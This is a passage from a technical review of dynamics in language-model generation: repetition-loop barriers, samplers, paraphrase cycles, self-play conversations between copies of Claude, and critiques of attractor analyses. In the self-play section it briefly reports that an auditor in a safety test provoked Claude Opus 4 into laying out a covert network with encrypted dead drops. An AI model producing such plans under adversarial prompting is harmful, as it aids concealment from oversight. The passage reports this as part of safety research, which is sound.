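For example, let the first barrier be 2, with one competitor per cycle. If the barrier grows linearly by 0.5 per cycle and T is 0.5, about 97 percent of runs never leave the loop. If it grows logarithmically with γ = 1, the result at T = 0.5 is almost the same. With logarithmic growth at T = 1, the chance of leaving in cycle c falls only like 1/c, so every run eventually leaves, though more than a third are still in the loop after 1,000 cycles.

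A barrier that levels off gives an ordinary metastable state, with a constant chance of leaving from then on. If a program recomputes everything from a fixed window, the barrier must level off once copies of the loop fill the window. Experiments are needed to show how it grows before that point.

### Measured barriers

Farid gave 40 short prompts each to GPT-2 and Pythia-160M and decoded greedily for 320 tokens. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. He computed the probabilities of leaving the loop from the stored logits and checked some of them by sampling 128 continuations at a time. The calculated and sampled shares of runs still in the loop never differed by more than 0.07.

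In GPT-2, the median barrier rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At T = 0.5, the rise from 0.36 to 3.63 makes the factor exp(−Δ/T) almost 700 times smaller. Only loops of at most 16 tokens can complete twenty cycles in 320 tokens, so the median for the twentieth cycle comes from fewer, shorter loops. This selection does not explain the growth over the first few cycles, because the barrier was higher in cycle 6 than in cycle 2 in all 36 GPT-2 loops where the two could be compared, and in 35 of 37 loops in Pythia-160M.

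A saturating curve fitted best for 21 of the 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of the 37 Pythia-160M loops. The fitted barriers levelled off at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M, with most of the rise in the first few cycles. The model's internal state settled at a similar pace. Compared with one cycle earlier, the output of GPT-2's final layer had changed by 51 percent of its typical length in the first cycle and by 1.3 percent in the twelfth. The change then stayed near 1 percent rather than falling to zero, because the context was still growing. The logits depend only on this output, so they settle too.

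A barrier that levels off over a dozen cycles may still change over hundreds. Chen and Wang pasted up to 200 copies of a sentence into eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For a typical token, the log-odds of continuing the loop rose steeply at first, and in most models they were still rising slowly at the end. These log-odds compare the loop token with all its competitors combined, so they are closely related to the logit gap. But an exit depends mainly on the loop's weakest step, which may stop strengthening while a typical step continues to strengthen. After 200 copies, the chance of leaving the loop during the next copy at T = 1 ranged from about one in ten in Llama-3.2-3B to one in 6,000 in Qwen3-8B.

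The ceiling that Xu and colleagues observed cannot settle the question either, because they plotted probabilities. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks flat on their plot, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds and makes leaving the loop ten times less likely.

### How long a loop lasts

Suppose the barrier has levelled off at 4.2, the GPT-2 median, and each cycle has three exits of this height. At T = 0.5, the chance of leaving the loop is 3 · exp(−8.4) per cycle, or about one in 1,500, so half of the runs have left after about 1,030 cycles (ln 2 divided by this chance). At T = 0.8, half have left after 44 cycles.

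The same calculation gives the half-survival temperature, at which half of the runs are still in the loop after N cycles:

T½ ≈ Δ∞ / ln(mN / ln 2).

This temperature falls slowly as N grows, because a longer run has more chances to leave the loop. Farid computed it for each GPT-2 loop from all the logits, starting after the second cycle. The median fell from 0.67 for one more cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. So these loops have no fixed temperature below which they hold and above which they break.

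The illustration reproduces this slow fall but gives temperatures that are too high. It implies about 0.50 for 1,024 cycles instead of 0.40. At T = 0.40, it predicts that half of the runs would last 8,400 cycles, about eight times as long as in the full calculation. The main reason is that many tokens with larger gaps can also end the loop at these temperatures. Each is unlikely, but a vocabulary of 50,000 contains a great many of them. Fitting the formula to the GPT-2 medians gives a barrier of 7.0 and about 40,000 exits per cycle. These numbers describe the combined effect of all the competing tokens, not a particular gap or a count of particular tokens.

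For short runs, the illustration fails mainly because it starts with the full barrier, while real loops are still shallow in their third cycle. It puts the half-survival temperature for one cycle at about 3, but Farid obtained 0.67. When he let the barrier grow as it did in each loop, a model with three exits per cycle came much closer, with a typical error between 9 and 25 percent for horizons of 4 to 256 cycles.

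The value for 1,024 cycles is also an extrapolation, which assumes that the last cycle Farid recorded would repeat unchanged. A 23-token loop repeated 1,024 times would be more than twenty times as long as GPT-2's context window. If the barrier kept rising slowly, as in many of Chen and Wang's models, the true half-survival temperature would be higher.

Barriers also rose with model size. In four Pythia models trained on the same data, the median saturated barrier increased from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at 1 billion, and the half-survival temperature for 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Nobody has reported the same measurement for models above 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

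Larger models may still loop less often, because a loop that is hard to leave is not necessarily easy to enter. At low temperature, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 76 percent of answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 37 percent of those from a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. Chen and Wang found loops in 15.6 percent of texts from one 4-billion-parameter model and 4.5 percent of those from a 35-billion-parameter model.

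### Samplers that close the exit

Like top-p, min-p sampling can lock a loop by discarding every other token. It keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. If the fraction is one tenth and the sampler applies it before the temperature, a step locks when its logit gap exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3. The median GPT-2 barrier reached that value in the sixth cycle, so about half of Farid's loops would have been locked by then.

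Chen and Wang tested each of their eleven models on 150 repeated sentences and other short passages. With top-p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages were locked throughout the last ten copies measured, but none were without truncation.

In practice, a loop can continue until a text ends without being locked. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens and a temperature of 0.6. With plain sampling, 53 of 360 texts from Qwen3-4B and 40 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in loops that ran to the limit. With the models' recommended samplers, which discard unlikely tokens, the counts were 59 and 54, so most of these failures did not require a lock.

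Lowering the barrier can also free a text from a loop. A repetition penalty does this by subtracting from the logits of tokens that have already appeared. With a fixed penalty, a loop can still lock if its barrier grows high enough. In ten of the eleven models, at least 77 percent of the passages stayed locked despite a fixed penalty of 1. A penalty that grows with every repetition eventually exceeds any barrier that has levelled off, provided the sampler takes enough of the earlier text into account.

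A popular sampler called DRY tries to do this by making the penalty grow exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, it stops measuring the passage at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. When Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every six tokens, 61 percent of the locked passages stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2 percent when they inserted one after every eight. They then added a penalty that depends on the number of repetitions rather than the length of the passage. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this penalty reduced the number of loops that ran to the limit from 150 to zero.

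Such penalties also suppress repetition that the user wants. When asked to copy a text several times, two models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with their usual samplers, but only about 10 percent of the time with DRY, with or without the new penalty.

### The temperature window for coherent text

Raising the temperature gets a text out of exact loops, but it can also make the text incoherent. Farid sampled three texts per prompt at each of twelve temperatures and sorted them automatically. He classed a text as repetitive if it reused more four-token sequences than 95 percent of human passages, and as incoherent if a separate language model gave it a lower average probability than 90 percent of human passages. He classed the rest as coherent, although neither test measures meaning.

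The share of coherent texts peaked at T = 0.8, at 82 percent for GPT-2 and 71 percent for Pythia-160M, and fell below 25 percent at both 0.6 and 0.9. For two GPT-2 prompts and five Pythia-160M prompts, no temperature avoided both kinds of failure. The range of temperatures that produced mostly coherent text was wider in the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, where more than half of the texts were coherent from 0.7 to 0.9.

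Text that leaves an exact loop often stays repetitive instead of becoming coherent. In GPT-2, fewer than half of the texts ended in exact loops above a temperature of about 0.43, but loops and other repetitive texts together remained the majority up to about 0.67. Between these temperatures, many texts had no exact loop but kept returning to the same phrases.

Farid also built three controllers for GPT-2 that respond to repetition while the model writes:

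- The first raises the temperature when it detects a loop. From a base temperature of 0.3, it reduced the share of looping texts from 68 to 6 percent, but the other 94 percent were still repetitive.
- The second deletes the loop back to its first token, forbids that token there and samples again. At T = 0.5 it removed every exact loop, but 91 percent of the texts stayed repetitive.
- The third continuously adjusts the temperature according to recent repetition and surprise. Depending on the settings, between 21 and 83 percent of its texts were coherent, so at best it matched the 82 percent from a fixed temperature of 0.8.

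According to Farid, the controllers change the noise, while the trap is stored in the context. This explanation fits the first and third controllers well. The second does change the context, so its failure suggests that the text before the loop can already make repetition more likely.

### Repetitive reasoning

Reasoning models can get stuck without repeating a single sentence exactly. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 school mathematics problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens. At T = 0.2, it kept returning to the same step with phrases such as "Wait, let me check again", and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. None ended in an exact loop. The model answered 28 percent of the problems correctly at T = 0.2, 61 percent at 0.6 and 22 percent at 1.0, which suggests a similar window. With only 18 problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance.

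Rephrasing can also lead to an exact loop. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, that tend to cause loops. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 62 percent of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, looped on about 5 to 7 percent. In one example, they sorted the sentences into 200 groups according to the model's internal states. The sequence of groups became periodic while the wording was still changing, and the model started repeating itself word for word only later.

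Duan and colleagues call the earlier phase a "semantic attractor", but their evidence supports a weaker description. A sentence's group is an observable that leaves out much of the context. The rephrasing also turned into exact repetition, so it may have been only a transition into the loop. Calling the phase an attractor would require defining a set of contexts that includes both the rephrasings and the exact loop, and showing that texts from many starting points enter that set and stay in it.

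A higher temperature does not remove the cause of repetitive reasoning. In a graph task, Pipis and colleagues trained a network on walks that also explored wrong branches. The network looped much less at T = 1, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, because it still gave the correct branch too little probability and wandered before finding it.

The barrier of an exact loop has no direct counterpart when a model keeps rephrasing the same step, because the context changes on every round and there is no fixed sequence of logits to read. A competing token may also begin another version of the same thought, so choosing it is not always an escape. The relevant quantity would be the total probability of all continuations that abandon the step, which one could estimate by sampling many continuations and judging each one. Pipis and colleagues tried a version of this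 on one mathematics problem. They sampled continuations from both the student and its teacher, starting from the student's text just before its final loop. The teacher's continuations were far more likely to contain an idea that advanced the solution.

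## Repeated rewriting and conversations between models

Programs can also feed whole replies back to a model, as when a model revises its own draft or two models talk to each other. Researchers can read the chance of leaving an exact loop from the logits. In these processes, though, many different wordings count as the same paraphrase or the same kind of conversation, so researchers have to run the process and compare the texts.

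### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The main experiment used 1,000 English sentences with eight models and 400 Chinese sentences with four models. The eight models included GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In each round the model received only the latest version, so the state was a single text. The model wrote ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6, and the most probable one became the input for the next round.

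The versions soon began to alternate. In one example, GPT-4o-mini rewrote a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. In rounds 7 and 9 the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", and in round 8 it "acts as a protection". To measure the alternation, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance d, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They compared every version with the one two rounds earlier:

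τ = 1 − (1/13) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where i runs from 3 to 15. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On the English sentences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Llama3-70B 0.60.

A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score indicates a cycle only if neighbouring versions differ. Wang and colleagues plotted the differences between all pairs of rounds and found that the even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did the odd-numbered ones, but the two groups were clearly different. In a later test with a prompt that demanded varied grammar, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68.

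But 0.33 is also far from an exact return. Even in the filibuster example, rounds 7 and 9 differ slightly. The process returns to similar wordings, so it has a limit cycle only if similar wordings count as the same state.

Wang and colleagues attribute the two-step cycle to the fact that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. They measured how unlikely each version was under the model given the previous one, and how unlikely the previous version was given the later one. Both values fell over the rounds and became nearly equal. The ten candidates also grew more alike.

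A toy example shows how this can produce a cycle. Suppose a sentence has four phrasings, A, B, C and D, in order of the probability the model gives them, and the model always picks the most probable phrasing that differs from its input. From D it moves to A, then alternates between B and A. If it must also avoid the version before its input, it cycles through A, B and C. Wang and colleagues found the same change in real models, where the period rose from two to three when they also showed the model the version before its input and asked for a text that differed from both. The length of the cycle therefore seems to depend on the task rather than on a period built into the model.

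The two-step pattern persisted through most of the changes Wang and colleagues tested on paragraphs. It remained when they picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more but did not remove the pattern, and raising it further produced only nonsense. The prompt requiring varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5 percent of the text after every round lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped the positions of words. Because these edits were repeated every round, they do not test whether a text returns to its old pair of wordings after a single disturbance.

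The result with alternating models is the most informative of these because it suggests that different models tend toward similar wordings. For example, Llama3-8B assigned higher and higher probability to the successive versions, even when other models had written them.

However, the cycle also depends on how the program selects a candidate for the next round. Always selecting the most probable of ten is close to greedy decoding. The alternation weakened when the program selected a random candidate, and weakened further when it selected the least probable one, although the text then strayed more from its original meaning. Fifteen rounds also allow only about seven repetitions of a two-step cycle, too few to estimate how long it would last.

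A stable cycle doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. Translating paragraphs into another language and back scored 0.87, but the task forces the alternation, since every second version is in the same language. The score only shows that one round trip changes little, and small changes can add up. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that distortion accumulates along chains of translations, and that how much depends on the languages and the complexity of the chain. In similar experiments, reported in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues found that some chains reached a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones for as long as the experiment ran.

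### How the instruction changes the outcome

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, tested two instructions on the same open model with 8 billion parameters. With each instruction, the model started from the same sentence, about the power of music to connect people, and rewrote it for 50 rounds at a temperature of 0.8. One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping exactly the same meaning. The other was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

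Tacheny compared the sentences using their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and a similarity scale fitted to human judgements. With the fluency prompt, the similarity between consecutive sentences was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. With the negation prompt, the similarity between consecutive sentences mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

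Tacheny looked for stretches of rounds in which the sentences stayed close together, and called the centre of each stretch an attractor. The fluency prompt produced five, two or one attractors, depending on how wide a stretch could be, and the negation prompt produced none at any setting. The definition is openly practical, but it differs from the strict ones because, under those, the number of attractors in a system does not depend on the resolution of the measurement. The wording also never settled, and round 50 still produced a new sentence.

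Staying close to the starting text also doesn't show attraction. A rule that returned every text unchanged would keep the similarity at 1 forever without drawing any two texts together. The fluency prompt included an instruction to preserve the meaning, and the model mostly followed it. Showing attraction would require starting from different sentences and checking whether the runs approach each other. If the model follows the instruction, rewrites of a sentence about music and a sentence about tax law should remain dissimilar.

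The experiment shows that one model can stay near a meaning or drift away from it, depending on the prompt. Tacheny concludes that the transformation, not the model, controls the behaviour, but an experiment with a single model cannot show that the model doesn't matter.

The wandering is a little surprising, because negating a sentence twice should bring back the original. Tacheny thought the negation prompt might cause an oscillation, but saw none. The summary and the abstract rewording probably discard detail that the next step can't recover. This would fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that cycles arise in tasks that a model can reverse.

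Both studies had models paraphrase repeatedly, but only one reports a two-step cycle. Much of the difference may come from what they measured. Edit distance counts every switch from "safeguard" to "protection", while an embedding of the meaning hardly changes. The sampling also differed: Tacheny drew a single reply per round, while the other study kept the best of ten.

### Two copies of Claude

In a conversation, each reply depends on the whole exchange so far, and nobody asks the model to preserve a meaning. The simplest case is self-play, a conversation between two copies of the same model. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of Claude Opus 4, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript,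 96 times on average. The copies then thanked each other profusely and entered a spiritual phase, which Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, one of the experimenters recalls reading a batch of such transcripts and finding that basically all of them followed this path. The conversations also began in nearly the same way, however. Two hundred runs from similar openings show that the sampler's randomness has little effect on their general direction, but they provide little evidence about the size of the basin, which is the range of openings that lead to the same path.

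Anthropic's automated safety tests are more useful for that purpose, because they gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13 percent of these conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and Claude Opus 4 began by laying out a covert network with encrypted dead drops and ended with short lines about a gateless gate. Rodriguez, introducing a podcast about the experiments, also reports that the state appeared in conversations that began as adversarial. The state can therefore arise outside idle chat between two assistants, though the 13 percent figure may depend heavily on which tests Anthropic ran.

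When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence. In Markov chain terms, the option to stop added a "finished" state, which the conversation usually reached before the bliss state. The bliss state therefore depends on the program that keeps prompting for another reply as well as on the two copies of Claude Opus 4.

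### The endings change with the model

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers compared several generations of Claude under the same conditions. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. Each model again held 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself, after variations on the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic gives these figures for the most distinctive endings:

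| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The bliss ending did not occur in the 4.5 generation or later models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, and Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience. The number of emoji per conversation ranged from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

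The set-up was the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models. The cause of these conversations' endings is not common to all language models talking to themselves, or even to all versions of Claude, so a claim about the "Claude attractor" has to specify the version.

None of these endings occurred in all of a model's conversations. About two thirds of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in some other way, although the openings were nearly the same. An opening therefore has a certain probability of leading to each ending, and the random choice of tokens determines which one the conversation reaches. This differs from a ball moving without noise, whose starting position belongs to one basin.

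The percentages also describe where the conversations stood after 30 turns, not how often they left a state. A long exchange of single emoji resembles a repetition loop, since each new emoji gives the model another example to copy. It may be just as hard to leave, but the percentages do not give its residence time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published three months later, lists no section on self-play, so it does not extend the comparison.

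### Debates between models

To find out which model's replies shift when two different models talk to each other, Ko and Geiping first needed to know where each model's replies end up when it talks to itself. They therefore ran 20-turn debates between two copies of the same model on 20 topics, with one copy arguing for a proposition and the other against it. They turned every reply into an embedding, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared the final replies of different models.

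Their separation score divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. It ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour. But the score is above 1 for almost any data. If W(A) and W(B) are the spreads of the two groups and D is the distance between their centres, the score works out as

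S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A).

Two groups of replies with the same centre and spread would score 2, so the range from 1.50 to 4.08 is not by itself evidence of separation.

Other measurements support a weaker claim. Ko and Geiping computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. In a two-dimensional projection, the score was 0.07 when they grouped the final replies by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The grouping by model is weak, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it persisted in several controls. The models still ended in different regions when both copies were neutral discussants instead of opponents, repeated runs with three random seeds ended in similar places, and a second embedding model gave similar results.

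So each model's final replies are recognisable, although a consistent writing style could produce that without any attraction. An attractor should also bring conversations with different starting points closer together. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank in three of the eight models and grew in five. It grew most, by a factor of 2.6, in Claude Opus, which debated for only 10 turns. Some growth is unsurprising because every debate opened with a similar neutral statement. Still, most of these models did not show the contraction that Ko and Geiping's analogy with basins suggests.

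The regions do provide reference points for the mixed debates. When model A debates model B, the pull on A is how far along the line from A's usual endpoint to B's its final reply falls, where a model's usual endpoint is where it ends when it debates itself. A pull of 0 means that A ended level with its usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means that it moved all the way to B's. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Haiku faced five different partners, but GPT-4.1 nano faced only GPT-4o mini, so nano's high score may reflect that pairing.

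On average, the two models in a mixed debate ended 24 percent closer together than in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68 percent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart. The final replies lay well off the line between the two reference points, but most of this displacement was no larger than the ordinary variation between topics.

The models' writing shifted toward that of their partners. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than any other model in self-play, and when it was paired with other models, they began to do the same. Models that praised their partners a lot tended to make them more flattering. A mixed debate thus usually ends somewhere between where the two models end in self-play.

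### Why do conversations converge?

These endings have several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. The best known is that a conversation amplifies small biases. Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduces it with an image model that repeatedly copies its own picture until the result is a grotesque caricature. When two copies of a language model talk, each would respond with slightly more warmth or interest in consciousness than its partner had shown. A tendency that grows by 10 percent per turn becomes 17 times as strong in 30 turns. In the double well, the distance between the hilltop and a ball released just beside it grows in the same way.

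One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that Claude must have countless slight biases and asked why conversations keep ending with this one. A possible answer within the theory is that a bias's growth rate matters more than its initial strength. After 30 turns, a bias that grows by 10 percent per turn overtakes one that started four times as strong but grows by 5 percent. But without measurements of these rates, the theory can be made to fit any ending after the fact.

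Amplification explains the gradual path from philosophy to gratitude to bliss well, but it fits the debates less well. When Ko and Geiping gave both copies neutral roles and asked for their opinions after every turn, the opinions settled at a level typical of the model instead of becoming more and more extreme. So, at least for opinions on controversial topics, two copies sharing a bias is not enough to make it grow.

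A second possibility is that both copies have the same default persona, a consistent character expressed in their replies, and that it becomes more prominent when no human directs the conversation. Another comment on Alexander's post gives a simple version of this idea, in which two AI assistants have little to talk about except being AIs, so they move on to consciousness and then spirituality. The commenter guessed that the bliss state would not occur in other settings. Anthropic's safety tests are evidence against that guess, because the state appeared even when the model had a task or a role.

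The persona explanation accounts for the differences between models, which persist across topics, roles and random seeds. It also fits the shift from consciousness to other topics in newer versions of Claude, whose training presumably gave them a somewhat different character. But it explains the first few turns better than the last ones. A reflective assistant may well begin by talking about its own nature, but some amplification also seems necessary to produce a conversation with 2,725 spiral emojis.

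Self-play also differs from most conversations because no new information enters. Anthropic observed that some copies began by inventing a small task to pursue together, but this structure faded within a few turns. They then either tried to end the exchange or drifted into repetition. Something similar happened in another Anthropic test, where a user sent Mythos Preview only "hi" over and over. The model usually invented an elaborate story and developed it for 50 to 100 turns, but its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji or a bare "hi". This test used only one copy of the model, so such a collapse can happen without a second copy.

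However, a lack of new information is not enough for convergence. Tacheny's negation loop received nothing from outside, yet it kept drifting for all 50 rounds without converging. Nor is a lack of new information strictly necessary for the bliss state, which also appeared in Anthropic's safety tests, where an auditor kept supplying new messages. It also does not explain why one model ends in spiritual language and another in goodbyes. A direct test would be to introduce unrelated text halfway through a conversation and check whether the ending changes.

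The last explanation is that the models had no permitted way to stop. They had to keep replying even when they had nothing left to say, and short pleasantries or symbols are an easy way to do that. Claude Opus 4's early exits support this directly, since the only reported change was the option to leave. The endings of Mythos Preview's conversations also fit this explanation. In one transcript, two copies wrote a sonnet together and then said goodbye. One promised not to answer again, but the program required another reply, and the two continued to exchange farewells and emoji.

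This explains why the conversations become so strange, but not what the models do once that happens. Opus 4.1 and Mythos Preview were equally unable to leave, yet their conversations ended very differently. The explanation also fits the safety tests poorly, because those conversations had a task, and some reached the bliss state while the auditor was still trying to get a result.

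## Testing an attractor claim: observables, disturbances and chance

A conversation that ends in emoji, or a paraphrase that alternates between two wordings, may be in an attractor, a metastable state or neither. Except in exact repetition loops, researchers usually have only the text, or numbers computed from it, from a limited number of short runs. Several common analyses of such data find attractors where there are none.

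### What an observable hides

An embedding is an observable, so two contexts with nearly the same embedding can have different futures. Sorting embeddings into clusters removes more information. Suppose three contexts repeat in the order A, B, C, and that A and B belong to cluster X while C belongs to cluster Y. The observer sees X, X, Y, X, X, Y. The cluster that follows an X depends on the cluster before that X, so the clusters do not form a Markov chain even though the contexts do.

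Pooling runs from different contexts can distort residence times. Suppose that half the runs enter a cluster in a context where they have a 20 percent chance of leaving it at each step, and half in a context where the chance is 2 percent. In the first step, 11 percent of the runs leave. After 20 steps, almost all the remaining runs are in the second context, and only 2.3 percent leave in the next step. The cluster seems to get harder to leave with time, as a repetition loop does, although each run's chance of leaving stays the same. Farid could rule this out for repetition loops because he measured the barrier of each loop separately.

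An observable can also make a process look slower than it is. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Pawel Kaplanski embeds the last 4,000 characters of a text that grows by about 600 characters per step. Consecutive excerpts overlap by about 85 percent, so their embeddings would stay close even if each new passage were unrelated to the one before.

### Clusters and smooth curves without basins

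Researchers usually sort embeddings with k-means. They choose k, and the algorithm divides the points into k groups, keeping each point as close as possible to the average of its group. It does this even when the data has no separate clusters. If points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with k = 2 puts the border at 0.5. A text whose embedding moves from 0 to 1 at constant speed over 100 steps then seems to stay in one cluster for 50 steps, switch suddenly, and stay in the other for 50 more.

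Kaplanski compares how long real runs stay in a cluster with how long copies of those runs stay there when their steps are shuffled. This shows that order matters, but the drifting text would pass the test too. A stricter test is whether the early part of a run predicts its final cluster. In a paraphrasing loop, a classifier that saw only step 10 predicted the late cluster correctly in 90 percent of runs. Accuracy fell to 60 percent when the test runs came from kinds of prompt absent from the training data, such as philosophical questions or practical advice. It fell from 60 to 34 percent in a dialogue between two roles, but only from 80 to 73 percent in a loop that continued a text. Much of the apparent predictability therefore came from recognising the kind of prompt, since a text about philosophy, for example, starts in one part of the embedding space and may just stay there.

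The same problem affects "landscape" pictures, which show the places that runs visit most often as valleys. If no text ever moved, such a picture would have a valley at every starting point. Kaplanski uses these pictures only as descriptions, and their two dimensions account for 10 to 25 percent of the variation in the embeddings.

Researchers often choose those dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this method does to a random walk, in which every step is independent of the others. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, and the walk is long, component k contains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component alone has about 60 percent and the first two have about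 80 percent. The position along component k at step t of n is proportional to

cos(πkt/n).

The first component is half a cosine wave. It changes slowly at first, then faster, and levels off at the end, as if the walk had settled. Plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth arc. Both patterns appear even though the walk has no preferred direction and never settles. Running the process for twice as long and repeating the analysis can expose the artefact. If the levelling off moves to the new end of the run, it comes from the method.

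The smoothness of the curved paths that Fernando and Guitchounts found across Llama's layers is therefore not by itself evidence of attraction. But the paths of 1,000 different texts resembled each other, which independent random walks would not do.

Projection can also hide a real pull towards a centre. Suppose that each step removes a fraction α of the distance to the centre and adds a random kick of typical length 1. In one dimension, the state passes through the centre repeatedly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that in thousands of dimensions it stays at a distance close to 1/√(α(2 − α)), which is about 7 for α = 0.01, and practically never returns to the centre. This is because the kicks displace it a little in every dimension, and the squares of these small displacements add up to a nearly constant total. A researcher who waited for the text to return to the centre of a cluster would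 miss this attraction. The distance from the centre is more informative, because it levels off if there is a pull and keeps growing like the square root of time if there is none.

### An index borrowed from neuroscience

Some researchers compute a single index from the model's activations instead of following a run through clusters. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) adapts one from studies of wakefulness and anaesthesia. The researchers recorded 128 activations in GPT-2-medium while it generated 256 tokens, and treated each activation as a signal over time, like a channel in a brain recording.

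The index has two parts. For the first, they kept only the fluctuations with periods of about 7 to 20 tokens and assigned each channel j a phase θⱼ(t), its position within the current oscillation. The synchrony at token t is

R(t) = |(1/128) Σ exp(iθⱼ(t))|,

which is 1 if all channels are in phase and close to 0 if the phases are spread evenly. The standard deviation of R over time is M, which they call metastability, as many neuroscientists do. The second part starts from an exponent H that describes how long fluctuations persist. It is 0.5 for unrelated noise and higher if a fluctuation tends to continue. They convert it to

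E = exp(−(H − 0.7)²/(2 · 0.15²)),

which is largest at 0.7, a typical value for the waking brain. The index Ψ′ is the average of E and M after each has been expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below its mean across all runs.

Ugail and Howard computed it for 15 runs in each of five conditions:

| Condition | H | M | Ψ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
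| Prompts that ask for repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Reasoning prompts at temperature 2.5 | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Reasoning prompts, attention partly removed in late layers | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to weights in late layers | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

The index differed significantly across the five conditions. In pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple tests, reasoning differed significantly from high-temperature text but not from repetition. However, the reported statistics are inconsistent. The standard errors imply a t value of about 8 for the difference between reasoning and repetition, but the paper reports 2.48.

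Even with flawless statistics, separating these texts would not show metastability, since the number of distinct words would probably separate reasoning from repetition too. In the last two conditions, the damage was in layers 20 to 23, while the recordings came from much earlier layers. Later layers can affect earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes, so in these conditions the index measures a change in the text.

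Uncoordinated channels would also be expected to produce these values of M. For 128 independent random phases, the standard deviation of R is √((1 − π/4)/128), or about 0.041. M is between 0.039 and 0.041 in all five conditions.

A claim of metastability needs a set of states, a settling time and a residence time, and the index includes none of them. Repetition, the condition closest to such a long-lived state, had the lowest score. Ugail and Howard interpret the overlap between conditions as continuous variation rather than transitions between discrete states.

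### Disturbances and the stochastic floor

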